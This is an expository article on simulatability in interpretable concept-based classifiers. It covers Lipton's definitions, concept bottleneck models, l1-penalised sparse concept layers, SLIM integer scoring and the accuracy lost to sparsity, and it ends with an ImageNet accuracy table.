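# Simulatability as a test of interpretable concept-based models

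## What it means for a person to simulate a model

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can correctly predict a machine-learning model's output for a given input. It is one of several properties that researchers mean by interpretability, and they can test it directly by showing someone an input, asking for the model's output, and checking the answer. The models here are classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph or an email to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are now neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers (called parameters, or weights), and nobody predicts their output by following the arithmetic.

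Concept-based models are an attempt to get around this. A concept is a property with a human-readable name that may be present or absent in an input, such as "bed" or "striped chest". A concept-based model first computes a score for each concept and then derives the class from those scores. If the final step combines only a few concepts in a simple way, a person should be able to redo it. What counts as simulating partly determines whether people can do this, and how much accuracy a model loses when its builders keep the list of concepts short.

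### Stepping through the whole calculation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton objected that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished several meanings of it. The strictest requires that a person can simulate the model, which means taking the input and the model's parameters and working through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. The person needs no insight into the task, since they only carry out the calculations.

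*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) includes a worksheet for simulating a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The sheet has one line per input. The person fills in five products, adds them, adds 0.02, puts the total through the formula 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and marks "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The sheet suggests typing that last formula into a search engine, so the condition that people run the model without a computer is not strictly met. Slack and colleagues describe a defence attorney who might simulate a model to check that a client's machine-made risk score is correct.

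Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, though the limits of human cognition should confine the vagueness to several orders of magnitude. People could still disagree about whether a reasonable time is ten seconds or an afternoon.

Lipton suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. A decision tree, which is a branching sequence of yes/no questions that ends in a class, can be enormous even though any one input follows a short path through it. The computation can also vary between inputs while the size of the tree stays the same. Slack and colleagues give an example in which one input reaches its answer at depth 5 after 17 operations and another input to the same tree reaches its answer at depth 10 after 32.

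Lipton warns that no class of models is inherently simulatable. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though linear models, rule lists and decision trees all have a reputation for being interpretable. General claims about simulatability can only be comparative. For example, a sparse linear model, with most of its weights at zero, is easier for a person to simulate than a dense one on the same inputs.

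People often confuse simulatability with decomposability, which in Lipton's terms means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has its own intuitive explanation. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, wrote survey questions for both properties. In a simulatability question, respondents see the formula (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ set to 8 and x₂ to 6.28, and choose which of four numbers is closest to the output (−41). In a decomposability question, they see 5√sin(x − 3.14) and choose how the function behaves as x runs from −1 to 1. It stays bounded, but for about half of that range the sine is negative and the root has no value. Respondents can see this without computing any outputs. Virgolin and colleagues also note that there is no set protocol for measuring either property, so a multiple-choice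 score is one of several options.

A model can have either property without the other. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's strict definition, classifies some computationally heavy models as decomposable because a reader can examine the effect of each input separately. Conversely, a person can add two inputs labelled "feature 17" and "feature 203" in seconds, but the sum explains nothing because nobody knows what the features are.

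### Predicting the output on new inputs

Much of the later literature uses a weaker definition that doesn't require a full calculation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs by any method. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept-based explanations, scores this as the share of a model's outputs that a predictor guesses correctly. The predictor, either a person or a language model, reads a description of the task, studies some samples with the outputs of the model being explained, and then guesses its outputs for new samples.

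The same model can be simulatable under this behavioural definition but not under the strict one, or the reverse. If a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, a person who knows all the right answers can predict its output 95% of the time by giving those answers, without knowing how it works. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal balance their test items between the model's successes and its errors. Conversely, a person with a pencil and a full list of weights may satisfy Lipton's definition but have no sense of what the model will output until they finish the calculation.

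Most simulatability experiments use one of two tasks from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017). In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, as they first worded it, the person sees an input, an explanation and the output, and must find a change that would produce a different desired output. They also allowed for "related variants".

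Hase and Bansal used a variant in which the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. This has become the usual meaning of the term. They chose it because predictions are easier to collect in bulk than creative edits. They believed that nobody had measured this for machine-learning models before, although Slack and colleagues had asked people a very similar "what if" question a year earlier. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formalizes the variant. A predictor P receives the original input x, the model's output y and the changed input x′, and makes a guess P(x, y, x′). It then guesses again when also given an explanation e, P(x, y, e, x′). The explanation's value is the improvement from the first guess to the second.

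Doshi-Velez and Kim offered both tasks as simplified stand-ins for testing a system in its real application. They also described a cheaper kind of evaluation that involves no people and relies on a measurable proxy, such as sparsity. They said that someone should first show, in tests with people, that the proxy is a good one. The number of concepts in a classifier is such a proxy.

### Models that decide from named concepts

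Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it the form that most later work uses. The model has two parts:

input → concept predictor → concept scores → concept classifier → class

The concept predictor, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores. The concept classifier, f, turns the scores into a class, so the output is f(g(x)). "Bottleneck" means that x affects the class only through the scores. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) includes this condition in a formal definition in which every score is a probability.

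Because the model has two parts, it has two kinds of accuracy. Koh and colleagues call the rate at which f(g(x)) matches the true class *task accuracy*, and the rate at which the scores match the true concepts *concept accuracy*. Simulatability, by contrast, measures how well a person predicts the model's outputs, including its mistakes, so a person can perfectly simulate an inaccurate model.

A person can't feasibly run the concept predictor of such a model by hand. In the bird classifier that Koh and colleagues built, it is Inception-v3, an image network too large to step through in any reasonable time. The concept classifier is therefore the only part of the model that could be simulatable in Lipton's sense, and whether it is depends on its size. The bird classifier distinguishes 200 species by 112 attributes, and its concept classifier is a single linear layer with 200 × 112 = 22,400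 weights. The output is the species with the highest score, so a person has to calculate all 200 scores, which takes 200 worksheets of 112 lines each for one photograph. The sparrow classifier in Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, is also a concept bottleneck model with a linear concept classifier, but it separates only two species using six concepts ("white throat", "crested head" and so on), so one worksheet of six lines is enough.

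Some formulas made of concepts only approximate a model that has no concept bottleneck. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a 37-term formula for the class "bedroom" that begins +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee-table, +1.3 sky, −1.3 sofa, and runs down to −0.1 flower. A person can add the 1.3 for sky without knowing why sky should count towards a bedroom, which again shows the difference between simulating a model and decomposing it. The classifier behind this prediction is an ordinary neural network, and the formula is a separate logistic regression that Ramaswamy and colleagues trained to reproduce the network's outputs from concept labels.

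The fidelity of such a stand-in, which Ramaswamy and colleagues call "correctness", is how often it gives the same output as the model it describes. A person can apply the formula correctly and still mispredict the network wherever the two differ. In a concept bottleneck model, the concept classifier is the last stage of the model itself, so its fidelity is perfect as long as the person works from the model's own scores.

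A formula with a thousand terms could have perfect fidelity but very little simulatability, because a person would struggle to use it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, make a similar distinction between simulatability and faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's decision process. Faithfulness concerns the explanation alone, while simulatability also depends on how well someone can use it. The distinction is not completely settled, since *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays a view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model makes the predictions.

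### Two tasks under one description

"Predicting the output from the concepts" can mean two different tasks. In one, the person receives the model's concept scores and only has to apply the weights. The scores and weights determine the right answer, so the test measures arithmetic. Hase and Bansal raised a related objection to forward tests, that many explanations reveal the output outright. In the other task, the person receives the photograph, decides which concepts are present, and applies the weights to those judgments instead of the model's scores.

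The jobs also differ in how they grow with the number of concepts. If scores are ones and zeros, a person who has the scores adds up only the weights of the concepts present in that example, while a person who has only the photograph must look for every concept with a non-zero weight, including the absent ones. For a photograph containing four of the 37 bedroom concepts, both people do four additions, but the second must first search for all 37 concepts.

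A much smaller, made-up room classifier shows what can go wrong. Suppose training with an l1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, has left two concepts:

bedroom score = −0.5 + 1.5 × (bed) − 0.4 × (sofa)

Each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means "bedroom". For a photograph with both, the score is −0.5 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a probability of about 0.65. A person who only wants the class can skip the conversion, because a positive score always means a probability above one half. There are just four possible cases:

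| Bed | Sofa | Score | Probability of "bedroom" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.6 | 0.65 | bedroom |
| present | absent | 1.0 | 0.73 | bedroom |
| absent | absent | −0.5 | 0.38 | not bedroom |
| absent | present | −0.9 | 0.29 | not bedroom |

The sofa never changes the class, so a person can get every class right with the rule "bedroom if there is a bed", without using the weights. This meets the behavioural definition but not the strict one. Counterfactual questions can be easy in the same way. If a person knows that the output for a room with both a bed and a sofa is "bedroom", they can tell without calculating that it will still be "bedroom" after the experimenter removes the sofa. The sofa's weight is negative, so removing it can only raise a score that is already positive. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original question was what to change so that the class becomes "not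 bedroom", and the answer here is to remove the bed.

**Recognising the concepts.** Suppose the person now overlooks the bed because it is under a pile of coats. They compute −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 and predict "not bedroom", even though they have the formula and their arithmetic is correct. Overlooking the sofa would not have changed the predicted class, so the effect of a recognition error depends on the concept's weight. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants ticked concepts and software calculated the sum, and recognition errors were enough to give a wrong class the highest score.

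A person simulating a model can get the sum wrong. In a room with neither bed nor sofa, the score is −0.5, and a person who drops the minus sign gets "bedroom". Such mistakes are unlikely with three numbers but much more likely with 37 signed weights. The worksheets from Slack and colleagues isolate this kind of error because the people filling them in have all the inputs from the start.

**Disagreeing with the model's concept scores.** A person can recognise every concept correctly, add correctly and still mispredict the model's output. Suppose the concept predictor gives the photograph with both pieces of furniture a score of 0.2 for bed and 0.9 for sofa. The model calculates −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.56 and outputs "not bedroom", while a person who sees the bed gets 0.6 and predicts "bedroom". Forward simulation counts that prediction as a mistake, even though it is right about the room,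 and gives credit to a person who misses the bed as the model did. Bogani and colleagues give a similar example in which the concept predictor fails to detect a bird's striped chest and the model outputs the wrong species. The output becomes correct when a user switches the concept on.

Graded scores can prevent a person from reproducing the predictor's result even when the two agree about what is in the picture. With a score of 0.55 for bed and 1 for sofa, the predictor rates a bed as more likely present than absent, just as the person does. But the total is −0.5 + 0.825 − 0.4 = −0.075, so the class is "not bedroom". A person who answers only yes or no can't reach this result, because answering yes for bed counts it as 1 rather than 0.55.

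In two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues compare, the concept classifiers work on logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, which can be any positive or negative number. If the weight of 1.5 applied to logits, a barely detected bed (logit 0.2, probability 0.55) would add 0.3 and an obvious one (logit 4, probability 0.98) would add 6. Absent concepts would no longer drop out of the sum, since a confident "no sofa" (logit −4) times a weight of −0.4 would add 1.6 in favour of "bedroom".

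Even a well-trained predictor can produce this kind of disagreement. In CUB, the bird photograph dataset used for both bird classifiers, the usual training labels give every bird of a species the same concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with annotators' judgments of the individual photographs. The two differ on about one in five image–concept pairs, for instance because the label includes a leg colour but the legs are not visible. A concept predictor that learned the labels perfectly would therefore still often contradict a person looking carefully at the photograph.

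Using fewer concepts shortens the sum and gives a person fewer things to look for. The effect on the third kind of error is harder to predict. There are fewer scores to disagree about, but each remaining concept may affect the decision more. In the bedroom formula, a single disagreement about the bed is enough to change the class.

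## How an l1 penalty leaves a classifier with few concepts

To get a formula as short as the two-concept bedroom one, a builder usually starts with every concept on the list instead of picking out the bed and the sofa by hand. The l1 penalty, a term added to the training loss that grows with the absolute values of the weights, then removes many of the concepts. Statisticians call this method the lasso in ordinary linear regression.

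### Why some weights end at exactly zero

Take N photographs. For photograph i, cᵢⱼ is the score of concept j, and yᵢ is 1 if the room is a bedroom and 0 if it isn't. Logistic regression gives each photograph a score and a probability:

sᵢ = b + w₁cᵢ₁ + w₂cᵢ₂ + … + wₘcᵢₘ

pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ))

The loss for one photograph is −log pᵢ if the room is a bedroom and −log(1 − pᵢ) if it isn't. A probability of 0.65 for a real bedroom costs 0.43, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. Training looks for the weights that minimise

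average loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant b carries no penalty.

Whether a weight leaves zero depends on how fast the loss falls when the weight changes. For concept j, that rate is

gⱼ = average over all photographs of cᵢⱼ × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

The quantity gⱼ is the average product of the concept's score and the prediction error. If rooms with a lamp are bedrooms more often than the model predicts, gⱼ is positive for "lamp", and a higher lamp weight would reduce the loss. But the penalty grows at rate λ as the weight moves away from zero in either direction, so the weight stays at zero as long as gⱼ lies between −λ and λ. If the weight isn't zero, the changes in loss and penalty must balance, so gⱼ equals λ for a positive weight and −λ for a negative one.

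*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) gives these conditions for the lasso and extends them to other losses, including the logistic loss. Any set of weights that meets them is a solution because the loss plus the penalty is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives this reason for the squared-error case.

A squared penalty, (λ/2)(w₁² + … + wₘ²), known as l2, doesn't produce zeros like this. Its slope at zero is zero, so even a slight slope in the loss moves a weight away from zero. Suppose λ is 0.1 and gⱼ is 0.075 for the lamp. Moving the lamp's weight from 0 to 0.01 reduces the loss by about 0.00075. The l1 penalty for the move is 0.001, more than the gain, but the l2 penalty is only 0.000005. Under l2 the lamp gets a small weight, and so does nearly every other concept on the list.

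### One step of the calculation

Solvers for this problem typically repeat two operations. The first, a gradient step, adds the step size times gⱼ to each weight. The second, soft-thresholding, moves each weight towards zero by a threshold equal to the step size times λ, and sets the weight to zero if it would cross zero.

Suppose the made-up room classifier began with four concepts, and their weights are now 1.5, −0.4, 0 and 0. If λ is 0.1 and the step size is 4, the threshold is the step size times λ, or 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

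| Concept | Current weight | gⱼ | After the gradient step | After soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| sofa | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| lamp | 0 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0 |
| plant | 0 | −0.025 | −0.1 | 0 |

The weights return to their starting values, so this is a fixed point. It is also the fitted solution, provided that the constant has settled too. The values of gⱼ are λ and −λ for the two concepts in use and smaller than λ in absolute value for the other two, which satisfies the conditions. The step size doesn't affect the result. With a step size of 1, the gradient step gives 1.6, −0.5, 0.075 and −0.025, and applying the threshold of 0.1 gives the same weights.

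"Lamp" is missing from the formula even though lamps carry some information about bedrooms. The gⱼ for "lamp" is nonzero but too small for this λ. Someone reading the final formula can't tell "lamp" apart from a concept unrelated to bedrooms.

### Choosing how many concepts to keep

The builder controls the number of concepts indirectly, by choosing λ. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero and the model gives every photograph the same probability. As λ falls, concepts enter the formula and the weights already in it tend to grow. The series of classifiers from empty to dense is called the *regularisation path*.

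In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) compute the regularization path for 100 values of λ, from the smallest value that leaves every weight at zero down to a thousandth of that. Each fit starts from the weights of the previous one, which saves time. Their inputs are a neural network's unnamed internal features, but later work applies the same procedure to concepts. A concept that has entered the classifier can drop out again as λ decreases, so Tibshirani's version of the path algorithm checks for both entries and exits.

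Builders then use different rules to choose a point on the path. Wong and colleagues take the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, plot how well the formula works against the number of non-zero weights and choose the point where the curve flattens. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) chooses λ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Under the first two rules, the length of the formula depends on the data and can be more than anyone would want to add up.

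### Concepts that occur together

Suppose the list includes both "pillow" and "cushion", and every training photograph has either both or neither. Weights of 0.6 and 0 give every photograph the same score as weights of 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3. The l1 penalty is 0.6λ in all three cases, so the training data don't determine which of the two words appear in the formula. On a new photograph with a pillow but no cushion, the three formulas give different scores.

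Tibshirani gives an example with ten inputs and five observations. One algorithm found the weights −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497 for the first four inputs, and another found −0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0. Both are exact solutions and fit the data equally well, but someone reading the second would think the fourth input was irrelevant. The solution is unique with probability one if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, but yes/no concepts don't have that guarantee. The signs of the weights are more reliable than the choice of inputs, because two solutions at the same λ never give the same input weights of opposite sign.

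A common remedy is the *elastic net*, which mixes the two penalties:

λ[α(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|) + ((1 − α)/2)(w₁² + … + wₘ²)]

The elastic net penalty is the l1 penalty when α = 1 and the l2 penalty when α = 0. For the pillow and the cushion, the squared weights add up to 0.36 if one concept has all the weight and 0.18 if they share it equally, so the elastic net splits the weight equally. Wong and colleagues list a unique solution and this grouping of correlated inputs among its advantages. But the grouping makes the model harder to simulate, because a person has to look for two things instead of one.

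In practice the squared part is tiny. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, as do De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. This value of α lowers the soft-thresholding threshold from 0.4 to 0.396 and divides the result by 1.004. A bed weight of 1.9 after the gradient step becomes 1.498 instead of 1.5.

### Large datasets and many classes

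Both of these concept bottleneck models use the GLM-SAGA solver, which Wong and colleagues built because existing software couldn't handle datasets of more than a million images. Standard deep-learning optimisers estimate the gradient from small batches of examples, and they work poorly with a penalty that has a kink at zero.

GLM-SAGA also works in batches, but it keeps a table with the most recent prediction error for every training example. For each batch, it computes the gradient from the new errors, subtracts the gradient computed from the stored errors on the same examples, and adds the average gradient over the whole table. It then takes a step, applies soft-thresholding (in the elastic-net version) and updates the table. As the weights settle, the new and stored errors become nearly equal, so the two batch gradients nearly cancel and the result is close to the gradient over all the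 data. The table needs only one number per example and class, since the solver can recover the gradient by multiplying that number by the example's inputs.

On 50,000 images with 2,048 features each, GLM-SAGA computed a full path in 33 minutes, while glmnet, a standard package, took almost 13 hours. On 1,000 images glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes against 9. The comparison isn't quite even, because glmnet ran on an ordinary processor and GLM-SAGA on a graphics card. GLM-SAGA took about six hours to compute a path for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

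With more than two classes, each class k has its own constant and its own row of weights. The model computes a score for every class and converts the scores to probabilities by

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The loss is the negative log of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, and the penalty covers every weight in the table. A weight is zero under the same condition as before, except that the prediction error is now measured separately for each class.

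A short list of weights for each class can still add up to a large model. The ImageNet classifier that Oikarinen and colleagues trained has 4,505 concepts and uses 25 to 35 weights per class. That is less than 1% of the possible weights, but over 1,000 classes it comes to 25,000 to 35,000, more than the 22,400 in the dense bird classifier of Koh and colleagues. A person can easily read the thirty or so terms for "lemon", but to work out that the model's output is "lemon", they would also need to know that no other class scores higher.

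The l1 penalty also removes weights one at a time, so a concept that is absent from one class's formula can appear in many others. To shorten the whole list of concepts, the builder has to remove a concept from every class. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) does this with a penalty on groups of weights. It ranks the concepts by the sum of their squared weights across all classes, then gradually increases a penalty on all but the top K until only those K remain. In the main experiments, K is 16.

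### The model itself or a stand-in for another model

So far yᵢ has been the true class of the photograph. A sparse classifier trained this way can be the final stage of a concept bottleneck model, as in the work of Oikarinen et al. and De Santis et al. In that case, the main drawback of leaving concepts out is lower task accuracy.

The same mathematics works if yᵢ is the output of another model. The formula then approximates a black box, and whoever publishes it has to report its fidelity to the black box as well as the black box's own task accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues used an l1 penalty to fit the 37-term bedroom formula, which is an approximation of this kind.

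In tests of ELUDE, an earlier method from the same group, fidelity fell when the task became harder. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 112 labelled concepts to fit l1-penalised formulas to a scene-recognition network's outputs at different levels of detail. When the task was to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, a formula using six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of the network's outputs. With 16 scene categories, formulas using 29 concepts reproduced only 46.2%.

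Part of that loss is unrelated to the concepts. The photographs with concept labels weren't the ones the network was trained on, and even a linear model with access to all of the network's internal features matched only 78.0% of its outputs on them. (For indoor and outdoor scenes, the same check gave 97.7%.) The formula's accuracy also varied widely between categories. It reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" outputs but none in seven of the 16 categories, which may partly reflect how few photographs some of them had. A person using the formula would never correctly predict an output in those seven categories, which include "industrial-construction".

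ELUDE uses a second linear model to reproduce outputs that the concepts miss. After fitting the concept weights, it keeps them fixed and adds a small number of combinations of the network's internal features, chosen to reproduce as many of the remaining outputs as possible. With 16 categories, eight such combinations raised the fidelity of the whole explanation from 46.2% to over 75%. The combinations have no names, so the researchers could only guess what they meant from the images with the highest and lowest values. One, for example, seemed to respond to castle-like buildings. A person with only a photograph can't work out their values.

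A stand-in formula can describe a model badly even when the model has a concept bottleneck. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the dataset's yes/no concept labels to fit a formula to the outputs of Koh and colleagues' bird classifier. The formula reproduced only 29.4% of the outputs, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary network trained on the same birds. On average, only two of the formula's ten most important concepts for a species were also among the ten most important in the classifier's own weights.

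Ramaswamy and colleagues think the main reason is that the bird classifier depends on the exact values of its concept scores, which yes/no labels don't preserve. The sample was also small, with about 3,500 training photographs for 200 species, or roughly 17 per species.

The formula also depends on the photographs used to fit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using a different set of labelled photographs each time. For "bedroom", the concepts with the largest weights were bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind with one set, and bed, frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes with the other. For "hockey arena", they were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set, and plaything and road with the other.

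Fidelity has more than one definition. UFO can train a formula to match all of the network's class scores or only its final choice of class, and the formula can take concepts as yes/no values, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the average distance between the outputs of the formula and the network. When they trained the formula to match all the scores for 16 scene categories, the distance was 1.26 with unrestricted numbers, 2.54 with probabilities and 2.95 with yes/no values, so the version easiest for a person to use was the least faithful. For indoor and outdoor scenes, however, yes/no values gave a smaller distance than probabilities (4.20 against 6.79).

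### What the penalty does to the formula

The l1 penalty sets some weights to zero and shrinks the rest. In the room example, gⱼ for the bed is still 0.1 at the solution. If half of the photographs contain a bed, the true share of bedrooms among them is 20 percentage points higher than the average probability that the model gives them. A larger bed weight would reduce this error, but the penalty would rise by more than the loss fell. The shrinkage makes no difference to a person simulating the model, but someone who reads the weight of 1.5 as a measure of how much a bed matters will underestimate the bed's importance. The builder can refit the model on the selected concepts without the penalty, at the risk of fitting noise.

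The penalty is especially likely to exclude rare concepts. For a yes/no concept, the product in gⱼ is zero for every photograph without the concept and less than 1 for every photograph with it, so gⱼ can't exceed the share of photographs that contain the concept. With λ at 0.1, a concept that appears in 5% of photographs can't enter the formula, even if its presence always determines the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed something similar in their ELUDE formulas, which relied heavily on common concepts such as floor and sky.

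Standardising the inputs reduces this problem but makes absent concepts affect the score. The builder subtracts each concept's mean and divides by its standard deviation to put all concepts on the same scale, as GLM-SAGA assumes. Suppose a bed appears in 20% of photographs. Its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so "present" becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and "absent" becomes (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. With a weight of 0.6, a bed adds 1.2 to the score and a missing bed subtracts 0.3. A person working from this formula would have to include a term for every absent concept.

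The solution is to convert the weights back before showing them to anyone. Dividing 0.6 by 0.4 gives a weight of 1.5 for a bed that counts as 1 or 0, and the 0.3 goes into the constant. The model's outputs stay the same, but a person can now work out the sum by adding up the weights of the concepts they see. If the concept scores are logits, as in the models of De Santis and colleagues, the conversion restores the original scale, but absent concepts still contribute to the sum.

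A more basic limitation is that the penalty measures the size of the weights, not the effort of using them. One weight of 3 adds as much to the penalty as three weights of 1, though the three weights give a person three things to look for. A weight of 0.4 adds the same amount for a bed as for a sconce, though a sconce is much easier to overlook. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, object that methods like the lasso use penalties mainly to improve accuracy and don't produce the whole-number weights that make a formula easy to use.

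### Counting concepts and using whole numbers

Doctors have long used formulas that people can add up in their heads. The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or over and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief blockage of blood to the brain. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, point out that its designers chose the points themselves instead of learning them from data. Their own method, SLIM, learns such a score by minimising

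share of training examples misclassified + C₀ × (number of non-zero weights)

with every weight restricted to a small whole number, for example from −10 to 10. A very small l1 term breaks ties, so that the method prefers weights of 1 and 1 to the equivalent 2 and 2.

Unlike λ, C₀ can be read directly as the most training accuracy that the method will give up to remove one input. If C₀ is 0.01, the method keeps an input only if dropping it would lower training accuracy by more than one percentage point. The builder can also set a hard limit, such as at most ten inputs, or give each input its own penalty. Ustun and Rudin suggest separate penalties for doctors who prefer one measurement to another, and a builder of concept models could use them to penalize "sconce" more than "bed".

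SLIM would never produce the two-concept bedroom formula. The sofa doesn't change the class in any of the four cases, so removing it leaves accuracy unchanged and reduces the penalty by C₀. The rule "bedroom if there is a bed" needs only the score −1 + 2 × (bed). Logistic regression keeps the sofa because it improves the probabilities, which SLIM doesn't take into account. SLIM's version is better for someone who only has to predict the class, but it leaves out information for someone who needs to know how confident the model is.

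Fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights to whole numbers takes less computation, but the rounding can ruin the classifier. Suppose the score is −1 + 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c for three yes/no concepts. It is positive (0.2) when all three are present. After rounding, every concept has a weight of zero and the score is always −1. Multiplying by ten first avoids this failure but leaves larger numbers to add. Ustun and Rudin prove that whole-number weights can match the training accuracy of any given linear classifier if the allowed range is wide enough. The required range grows as the training examples get closer to the boundary between the classes.

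SLIM's drawback is that it can become very slow as the problem grows. Counting errors and non-zero weights gives no useful gradient, so the method has to search for a solution by integer programming. The 2013 version by Ustun and colleagues handled thousands of examples and tens to hundreds of inputs. This is enough for most medical studies and for a classifier with a few dozen concepts, but far short of ImageNet with 4,505 concepts. At that scale, the l1 penalty is attractive largely because it is fast.

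### Choosing different concepts for each example

A limit on the number of weights per class can be too strict when there are few classes or when photographs of one class vary widely. De Santis and colleagues note that with three classes and an average of five weights per class, the model can use at most 15 concepts. ImageNet's pineapple photographs show both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field, so the class may need many concepts to cover both, even though each photograph needs only a few.

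They therefore count active concepts per example. For each photograph and class, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, take the absolute value, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. In the made-up room classifier, a photograph with a bed and a sofa has contributions of 1.5 and 0.4. The bed accounts for only 79% of the total, so the count is two. With only a bed, the count is one. The average count over photographs and classes is the *Number of Contributing Concepts*, which the builder controls by adjusting λ as before. This number describes the length of an explanation well, but it may understate how much work someone must do with only the photograph.

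Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, make the selection part of the model. The concept scores come from CLIP, a pair of networks that measures how well a phrase matches an image. Each concept also has an on/off switch zᵢⱼ for each photograph, and the score for class k becomes

sum over all concepts of zᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ × (weight of concept j for class k)

A second linear model takes CLIP's internal representation of the image and computes the probability that each switch is on. Training penalizes probabilities that differ from a preset value of one in 10,000, so a switch tends to stay off unless turning it on helps with classification. The method uses no l1 penalty on the weights and no fixed list of concepts for each class.

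The resulting lists can still be long. One ImageNet photograph in Panousis and colleagues' work has about 217 active concepts out of 4,505. Their most accurate ImageNet model keeps an average of 7% of concepts, or more than 300 per photograph. For birds, the average is 13% of 211 concepts, or about 28. The ImageNet average is about ten times the 25 to 35 weights per class in Oikarinen and colleagues' model.

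*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) later extended the method with switches for separate patches of the image. Concepts for the whole scene determine which detailed concepts the model may use in each patch. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the switches to tell real images from generated ones and checks whether training with a different random seed selects the same concepts.

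The switches make a model harder to simulate than a fixed formula. With an l1-penalised classifier, a person can learn once which concepts matter for "bedroom" and then look for them in every photograph. With switches, the bed may count in one photograph and not in another, even if it is plainly visible in both. The model sets the switches using hundreds of unnamed numbers in CLIP's description of the image, so a person can do the sum only after seeing which concepts the model included.

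## What accuracy sparse concept classifiers give up

A sparse classifier may classify fewer photographs correctly than a dense one, because a penalty strong enough to remove the lamp from the bedroom formula also removes any information lamps provided about whether a room is a bedroom. Measured losses in accuracy range from less than one percentage point to more than 20, and a few sparse classifiers have been more accurate than the dense ones they replaced.

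### Sparse layers over unnamed features

In 2021, Wong and colleagues refitted the last layer of trained image and text networks to measure how much accuracy the networks lose when that layer is sparse. The layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are unnamed internal features rather than concepts.

On ImageNet, the dense layer uses 2,048 features for every class and classified 74.03% of images correctly. A sparse layer with 20 to 30 features per class reached 72.24%. Wong and colleagues then kept only the largest weights for each class (ten for images, five for text) and set the rest to zero:

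| Task | Dense, all weights | Dense, largest only | Sparse, all weights | Sparse, largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Sentiment of a text | 91.51% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 90.37% |
| Insults in comments | 72.72% | 50.00% | 77.14% | 75.80% |

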